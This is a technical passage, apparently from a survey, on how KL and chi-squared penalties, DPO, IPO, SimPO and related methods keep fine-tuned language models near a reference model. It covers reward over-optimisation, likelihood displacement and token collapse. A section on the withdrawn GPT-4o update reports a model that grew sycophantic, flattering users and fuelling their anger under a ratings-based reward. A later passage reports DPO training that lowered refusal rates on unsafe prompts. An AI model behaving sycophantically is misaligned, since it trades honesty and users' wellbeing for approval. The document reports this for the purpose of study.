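The last two rows show the earlier examples in which a policy exploits heavy tails to raise mean reward by about 1. The KL divergence almost vanishes, but the chi-squared divergence stays the same. No policy can raise the mean of any quantity by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference model. A policy with a small chi-squared divergence therefore can't exploit heavy tails in this way unless they are so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

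Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this fact to guarantee a minimum of true reward. They assume only that proxy and true reward have some positive correlation $c$ among the reference model's responses. Measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy reward is then $c$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. A policy can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}$, so the rest of any gain in proxy reward must come from true reward:

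$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left[\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right].$$

In the summary-length example, $c$ is 0.94. At half a nat, the chi-squared divergence is 1.72 and the formula guarantees a gain of 0.60 standard deviations of quality; the actual gain is 0.71. Beyond about 1.7 nats the formula no longer guarantees any gain, although quality stays above the reference model's until 8. At 10 nats the chi-squared divergence is nearly 500 million and the guarantee is useless. The guarantee is therefore informative only for small departures from the reference model, and calculating it requires estimating $c$, which requires some measurement of true reward.

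Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in RLHF, with a larger reward model standing in for true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Training with no penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Using a penalty therefore mattered far more than which one was used. The 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation across runs with the KL penalty (0.27), though results with chi-squared were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. But the reported scores are for the strength of each penalty that gave the highest true reward, and a developer usually cannot observe true reward.

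In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that over-optimisation in direct methods occurs partly because algorithms make poor use of a fixed dataset, and not only because the dataset lacks the necessary information. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. This amounts to penalising both chi-squared and KL divergence.

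The mixed penalty allows a much smaller increase in any one response's probability than a KL penalty does. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty, but only by up to about $1 + R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty. With $R/\beta = 10$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Let $C$ be one plus a comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable β, χPO's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. The same bound for a policy with four times the $C$ therefore requires four times the data. Existing guarantees for DPO depend on the policy that the data cover worst, even if a well-covered policy would be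 good enough.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy and that the χPO equivalents of the log-ratios stay within bounds. The constant in front of the square root grows exponentially with $R$. The best β depends on quantities that developers do not know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

A stricter penalty can also keep good answers rare. Suppose the right answer appears once in a thousand responses and has a reward of $R$, while all others have a reward of zero. With $R/\beta = 10$, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the right answer 96% of the time. Under the mixed penalty at the same β, the best policy gives it only about 1% of the time. Lowering β would help, but bad answers with mistakenly high scores could then become common more easily.

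### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was overly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

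Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trial had much the same weakness as the ratings used in training, since both measured whether people liked the answers. A separate trial is of limited use for detecting over-optimisation if it rewards the same fault.

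The case is weaker evidence about how far a model can safely move. OpenAI published no divergence figures or reward curves, so outsiders cannot tell whether quality first improved and then declined during training. The reward itself may have been at fault. If the new mix of signals rewarded flattery from the start, a tighter KL limit would have produced a less sycophantic model, but not necessarily a better one than before. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment.

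After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good.

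## How direct methods hold a model near its reference

DPO never samples responses from the policy, so it cannot penalise each one as RLHF does. The reference model affects training only through the loss on each preference pair, which restrains the policy much less directly.

### Turning the best policy into a loss

RLHF starts from a reward and looks for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues reversed the question and asked which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and rearranging gives

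$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Every policy therefore implies a reward for each response, up to the term $\beta\log Z$. Nobody can compute that term for a real model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. But $Z$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels.

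Call the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The *preference margin* is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than of the rejected one:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The implied reward gap is $\beta m$, so the policy also serves as a model of the labellers, in which they pick $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\beta m)$. DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$.

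In the earlier three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the log-ratios of the best policy at β = 1 are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Consecutive log-ratios differ by 1, as the rewards do, so subtracting one log-ratio from another gives the reward gap without $Z$.

If labellers compare each pair many times and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the labellers' real ones. Each margin then equals the reward gap divided by β, as it does for the best policy under RLHF. A pair that labellers split 73 to 27 has a reward gap of 1, so its best margin is 1 nat at β = 1 and 10 nats at β = 0.1. Under these ideal conditions, a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference.

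### The push on each pair

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, the probability that the policy, read as a model of the labellers, gives to the opposite choice. This weight starts at one half and falls as the margin $m$ grows. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out, the model could degenerate. DPO has no separate penalty on distance from the reference, so the falling weight is the only part of the loss that slows the policy's movement away from it.

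| Margin (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 | β × weight at β = 0.1 | β × weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.012 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.27 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

The last two columns show the full strength of the push. At first it is ten times as strong with β = 0.1 as with β = 0.01. By 20 nats it has fallen by three quarters with β = 0.1 but by only a tenth with β = 0.01. Beyond about 31 nats it is stronger with β = 0.01.

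### Two readings of β

Researchers describe β in opposite ways. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, treat it as the strength of the constraint, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), a larger β enforces stronger updates, while a smaller one anchors the policy more tightly. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, likewise attributes excessive drift to a high β. Both descriptions can be right, because a larger β moves the policy further in a short training run but less far in a long one.

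Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured both effects. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent, using the same learning rate for every β. Divergence from the reference was highest at an intermediate β. It was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, while at β = 0.0005 the policy barely moved.

To explain the peak, he assumes that learning on a pair effectively stops once the push falls below some small threshold $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ gives

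$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right).$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start. The final margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks as $\beta$ increases further.

Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, the usual choice for language models, rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. This masks much of this effect, though Kruzhilov still saw it at very small β, so with ordinary settings β acts mostly as a constraint.

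*Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) reports a similar pattern for SimPO, a related method that uses no reference model. A run with β = 10 began with larger updates than one with β = 2, but it collapsed later and peaked slightly lower on a mathematics test. The β = 10 run also had a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

The loss does not measure how far a policy has moved, because it depends only on the product $\beta m$. Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one that had twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their divergences differed by a factor of about three and their win rates on a chat benchmark by about 14 points. He suggests dividing the loss by β, so that β controls only the margin at which the gradient fades. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as changing the learning rate. It makes runs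 easier to compare but does not produce a better model.

### Why the loss sets no limit on distance

The loss covers only the listed pairs, so probability can move to responses that nobody compared, as the work on over-optimisation showed. Most datasets also record only one choice per pair, so the observed preference is 100% even where labellers would have split 73 to 27. The loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ then keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so no finite margin minimises it for any β.

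In practice, margins stay finite because training ends and similar pairs have conflicting labels. But β no longer determines where the policy would settle if training continued. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports the objection that DPO fits the data at the expense of the KL term when preferences are nearly deterministic.

RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels, but a reward model that has not fitted every label perfectly gives finite reward gaps, so the KL-penalised objective has a definite best policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

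### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods share an objective only if RLHF's best policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen response by at least the reward gap divided by β. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, it failed on 45.5% of preference pairs.

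The proof does not support this condition. To show that the methods differ when it fails, Yang and colleagues assume that labellers always choose the same response. Under that assumption, DPO's best margin is infinite whether or not the condition holds. If labels instead follow Bradley-Terry proportions, DPO and RLHF have the same best margins, again whether or not it holds. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the central substitution in DPO's derivation is valid in either case. Whether the methods agree therefore depends more on the labels than on the reference.

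The 45.5% figure is also hard to interpret. The average reward gap was only 0.02. On a Bradley-Terry scale, a gap that small would mean labellers picked the better response 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably not on that scale. The reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses typically differed by tens of nats, so the figure is close to the share of pairs where the reference model gave the rejected response the higher probability. This can happen just because the chosen response is longer.

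The paper identifies a real weakness in DPO. The method rewards improvement over the reference, so the loss can be low while the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. If the reference's log-probability is 47 nats higher for the rejected response, one standard deviation in this dataset, the margin must reach 47 nats before the policy gives both responses equal probability. At β = 0.1, the pair's gradient weight has by then fallen to 0.009.

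Yang and colleagues add an extra target margin to DPO to keep the training signal strong. They tested this with poor reference models, made by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, DPO's win rates were 15% to 17% after correction for answer length, while the new method's were 24% to 28%. With an ordinary reference and an older judge model, the scores were much closer, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for the new method. They also tried treating the reference as neutral wherever it favoured the rejected response, which directly removes the supposed cause of the weak signal. This scored 10 points below their method, so much of the gain may come from the larger margin itself.

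### A bounded margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the reward with a bounded quantity, the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy. It maximises this probability minus the usual KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts IPO with DPO, whose implied reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the penalty.

Suppose the comparison policy writes A and B equally often and A always beats B. A ties with itself, so it wins 75% of the time on average, and B wins 25%. The difference of one half plays the part of the reward gap, so the best margin is $1/2\beta$. IPO's loss is the squared distance from that target:

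$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

If the margin goes past its best value, the gradient moves it back. The table gives this best margin under each loss at β = 0.1 for different splits in labellers' preferences.

| Labellers choosing the better response | Best margin, DPO (nats) | Best margin, IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

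The same β thus constrains the model much more tightly in IPO than in DPO, which helps explain why IPO stayed closer to the reference in the over-optimisation experiments. The two readings of β do not conflict in IPO, because a smaller β both increases the initial gradient, which is proportional to $1/\beta$, and allows a larger final margin.

IPO's fixed target is too small to correct the ranking when the reference is badly wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. IPO also bounds only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward* points out, so both responses can become less likely while the margin stays on target.

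### Other divergences

The derivation of DPO also works with other penalties. Let $z$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and let the penalty be β times the average of some function $f(z)$ over the reference model's responses. At the optimum, the reward equals $\beta f'(z)$ plus a constant shared by every response, which cancels as before. KL divergence corresponds to $f(z) = z\log z$, whose derivative is $\log z + 1$. χPO adds half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, which makes the derivative $z + \log z$, up to a constant.

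The extra term restrains increases in a response's probability far more than decreases. Starting from the reference model, if the chosen response becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one stays the same, DPO's margin rises by 2.3 and χPO's equivalent by 11.3, so χPO's training signal weakens much sooner. If instead the rejected response falls to a tenth of its probability, DPO's margin rises by 2.3 and χPO's by 3.2.

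### Dropping the reference model

SimPO removes the reference from the loss altogether. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and aims for the chosen response to lead by a target $\gamma$:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. Averaging matters because every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so totals favour short responses. As Çağatan and Akgün note, the score also agrees with the likelihood that the model uses when it generates text, and DPO's implied reward often does not.

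The SimPO loss does not include the starting model, so the policy stays near that model only because training starts there and takes a limited number of small steps. *SimPO* (2024) nevertheless reports consistently better results than earlier methods.

ORPO has no reference model either, but it combines a preference term with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The supervised term keeps the model near the chosen responses by keeping them likely. *RainbowPO* (2024) traces SimPO's length averaging to ORPO.

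Liu and colleagues tested DPO with the reference removed and not replaced. They kept DPO's loss but used $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the implied reward. They prove that this corresponds to RLHF with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, the substitute that led to over-optimisation in Çağatan and Akgün's experiments. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this version scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.3% for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. ORPO scored 14.7% in a comparable setting. ORPO had earlier beaten a DPO model trained at β = 0.1, but it lost to DPO at β = 0.01, so a variant can look better because its baseline had a poor β.

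### Moving the reference or changing β

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during training. A hard update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. A soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's at every step. They argue that the loss surface flattens as margins grow, so a policy that has begun to assign less probability to the chosen responses has difficulty recovering, and that resetting the margins to zero makes the gradient larger again.

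This relaxes the limit on total distance. If training reached its ideal optimum before each hard update, every round would multiply the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and $k$ rounds would produce the same policy as one run at $\beta/k$. Soft updates can relax the limit further. The best setting for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model moved the reference at least halfway to the policy at each step. The reference trails by only a step or two at that setting, so the weight stays near one half and the loss barely limits the total movement.

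On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the moving reference raised a Llama 3 model's win rate by 9.5 points with DPO and 15.1 with IPO. It also produced better-rated answers at the same divergence from the original model, which a smaller β alone would not explain. However, those ratings came from GPT-4 and covered only 150 prompts.

Other methods keep the reference fixed and vary β. β-DPO adjusts it for each batch according to recent margins. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts it for each pair. The method estimates how strongly the policy would favour the chosen response at a slightly lower and a slightly higher β. If that preference rises steadily in one direction, the method uses the β on that side for that pair. It needs no extra model runs because it extrapolates from the policy and reference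 outputs that DPO already computes.

Lee and colleagues report that their method does better on chat benchmarks than β-DPO, a moving-reference method, and most other direct methods. They criticise the moving-reference method for updating its reference on a fixed schedule, whether or not the extra divergence helps.

*SP^2DPO* sets β for each pair before training, based on a language model's analysis of the pair, because a serious safety violation and a minor stylistic preference should not count equally. Chai's method raises β on uncertain batches and controls drift by also tracking the actual KL divergence, which plain DPO does not measure.

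### How strong a constraint, and to which model

Many developers use β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues tested smaller values on two 7-billion-parameter models, using each model's supervised version as the reference. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
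| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate output |

The best values of β were five to ten times smaller than the usual one, but close to the point of failure. Halving β from its best value lowered Tulu 2's score to below where it started. As β fell, Mistral gave the preferred response a higher probability in a growing share of held-out pairs, from 50% at β = 0.1 to 70% at β = 0.005, so this measure did not show the decline.

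Changes in the probabilities of individual tokens suggest why a small β is risky. As β fell, the probabilities of a few tokens changed far more than the rest, and some tokens became thousands of times less likely. The end-of-response token was among those whose probability fell most, and answers grew longer. A constraint on whole responses does little to prevent such extreme changes to single tokens.

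Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference with a stronger model. Mistral reached 20.3% with a better instruction-tuned model from its own family, but only 15.4% with the much larger Llama 3 70B. Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, reached 11.2% with Llama 3 70B, but fell below its starting score with the Mistral reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference needs to resemble the model being trained. With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1, far higher than before, which makes sense if staying close to the reference now means staying close to a better model.

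### Whether the variants beat plain DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants, using the same code and data. Li used each loss to train a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters five times on pairs of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems. Because 19 comparisons with DPO could produce a significant difference by chance, Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19. No variant beat DPO at that threshold.

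| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | −4.0 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 |

This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. DPO's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected test, so ORPO's lead of 4.1 points could well be real. Li also found a software bug that stopped the random seed from changing the order of the data, and 12 of the 20 loss functions produced identical final training losses in all five runs.

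SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, but its settings were unusual. Li used β = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.5, which set a target lead of 5 nats per token for the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with 0.5 nats in the β = 2 run in *Harnessing Negative Signals*. Because Li's target is so far out of reach, the push to widen the gap hardly weakens as training continues.

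The ranking also changed with scale. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8% accuracy, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and IPO at 81.4%. Li attributes much of the reversal to how reliably each model put its answer in the required format. The study ranked these losses by accuracy alone, so it does not show which keeps a policy closest to its reference for a given gain.

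## Why direct methods can make preferred answers less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the preference margin, so it can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the rejected response by 20 nats and that of the chosen response by 5, which makes the chosen response about 150 times less likely than before. The margin is then 15 nats, and at β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.20. The loss would drop by the same amount if the chosen response gained 15 nats and the rejected one stayed the same.

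In real training runs, chosen and rejected responses often both become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a run with a small Pythia model in which the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.9 nats and that of rejected ones by 26.4. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. Other responses must gain the probability that the chosen and rejected ones lose, and the training loss does not determine which responses gain it.

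A single gradient step shows how both can fall. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta_w = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l = g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The margin changes by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 5 and the overlap is 2, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 3, so the margin still grows by 2. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this link between the two probabilities "gradient entanglement" and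 notes that both can also rise together, which is a problem if the rejected response is unsafe.

### When the fall is harmless

Some fall in the log-probability of chosen responses is normal when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on those responses, as they often do. The average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model is minus the KL divergence weighted by that model, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) argues that chosen responses should therefore lose log-probability too if they resemble such samples. In the earlier example, where training moved the policy from 50% to 90% on response A, the average log-ratio over the reference model's samples is −0.51, even if A is the better answer.

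The exact wording of a long answer also matters little, so users will not notice if a 200-token answer loses 5 nats of log-probability and its paraphrases gain the probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. They suspect that it is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that mathematics is riskier because few responses are correct.

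### Similar answers

At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. Every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, and the inner product of that list with the hidden state is the token's score, or logit. The model then converts the scores into probabilities.

When both responses are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden state along the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. Whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out. Suppose the lists differ in only one number, which measures negation and is −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by 1 − 2 = −1, which is away from negation. The table shows what happens to a model that starts with 80% on "No".

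| Movement | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| −1 | 51% | 2% | 47% | 1 |
| −2 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 2 |

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement, and trained on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". The results were similar with IPO, and with models that had not had supervised fine-tuning, so the choice of reference model cannot be the only cause.

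For longer responses, they propose a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states along the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which has the same form as the gradient condition. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. Edit distance between the two responses did not predict the fall. Length may explain part of the score's success, because nearly all hidden states in these models have positive inner products, so a pair tends to score high when its rejected response is the longer one.

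Training a model with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts can make it refuse less often. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two responses to unsafe prompts. Researchers marked refusals as better and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most of the prompts before training, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and making the rejected refusal less likely also made the preferred one less likely.

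Adding a *likelihood term* to the loss, which rewards the model for raising the chosen response's probability, prevented this drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores worked better and raised the refusal rate. The pairs this filter removes tend to contain two refusals or two compliant answers, so developers might get much of the benefit by discarding such pairs without computing a score.

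### Pushing down unlikely text

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation, called the "squeezing effect". When training pushes down the log-probability of one token, a gradient step of size 1 on the scores raises the score of each other token by an amount equal to its own probability, so the likely ones gain the most.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B |
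|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% | 81% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 11% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

When training pushes down D's probability, it falls by less than one percentage point, but A's rises by eight, and most of that comes from B and C. If C belongs to a good answer, that answer becomes less likely even though nothing in the data counts against it. C's probability falls less when training pushes down B, which was already fairly likely.

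This example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. If the chosen and rejected tokens followed the same text, the two pushes would combine to raise one score and lower the other, leaving the remaining scores unchanged. But after the two responses diverge, the rest of the rejected response gets only the downward push. The change also affects similar text, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

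To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. When probability is this concentrated on the top tokens, a model can easily start repeating phrases.

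In a small experiment, Jian and colleagues found the same shift towards the model's most likely answer. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the most likely answer. Training made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely.

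If displacement comes from pushing down text that is already unlikely, rejected responses that the model might plausibly write should cause less of it. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a toy network with ten possible responses. Displacement was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 12%, as on-policy data might, rather than 2%. But displacement can be severe even with on-policy data, as it was when Razin and colleagues used refusals generated by the models themselves.

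As another remedy, Ren and Sutherland suggest including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a win rate of 47% against ordinary fine-tuning. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead weakens the push on a rejected response once its probability is very low.

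### A shift that the loss barely registers

Some models end up repeating a token that they originally almost never produced. Squeezing does not explain this, because it makes already likely tokens more likely. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a shift in the hidden states that is much the same for every prompt, every position and both responses in a pair.

Suppose the shift adds 30 to the score of one rare token. Where the model's top choice used to lead that token by 20 nats, the rare token now leads by 10 and takes almost all the probability. Every other token's log-probability falls by about 10 nats, so the chosen and rejected responses both lose about 10 nats per token, and the average difference between them hardly changes. Training on a loss that depends only on this difference therefore does almost nothing to undo the shift.

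The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by how serious their consequences would be. The loss trained the model to pick the best response in each list, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. It scored each response by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, with no reference model. The team trained only small added matrices (a LoRA adapter), not the original weights.

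The trained model gave the best response the highest score in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, mostly repetitions of the meaningless token "textt". Within 504 training steps, this token had gained 89% of the probability that the model took away from other tokens. Training all the model's parameters instead produced the same collapse. It began at step 250, within the range of 200 to 300 that the team had predicted.

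They repeated the experiment on 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original amount of training. In 12 of these, most of the released probability went to a single token. The other two cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". They tested two of the three models that did not collapse only up to three times the original amount of training.

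The team counted a run as collapsed if one token took most of the released probability or if most samples were degenerate, so the output of a collapsed run is not always visibly broken. For Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, only 8% to 21% of samples were degenerate by the usual count, although that count misses some failures. The log-probability of the chosen responses does not reliably indicate collapse either. In Gemma-2-9B it rose by 0.6 nats per token, yet 11 of the 12 saved samples kept repeating forms of "crash".

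Four tests support the claim that the shift causes the collapse:

- The team added the shift to the hidden states of a pretrained model that had received no preference training. The rare token took over on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect.
- They split the change in the hidden states into the shared shift and whatever was specific to each position. The shared part alone put the rare token on top almost everywhere, and the rest rarely did.
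- They subtracted the shift when computing the rejected responses' scores during training, so that it could no longer lower them. Llama-2-7B did not collapse.
- They removed half of the shift's effect on the scores of the collapsed model as it generated text. Degenerate samples fell from 100% to none, though the model still did not follow the answer format, which it had never learned.

These tests explain the collapse better than they explain why the shift grows. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone also produced a large shared shift, but it raised no token's score by more than 3.4. The shift seems to be an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning that the ranking loss directs towards particular tokens.

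### Why ordinary DPO did not collapse

Li and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs with several losses. The table gives the margin per token at which each loss's gradient weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting value, so that the loss has almost no further effect. The "dose" is how much the shift raises the token most at risk of overtaking the pretrained model's first choice, divided by the first choice's original lead over that token, so a dose above 1 puts that token on top. The last column is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the original model's.

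| Loss | Training length | Push fades at (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
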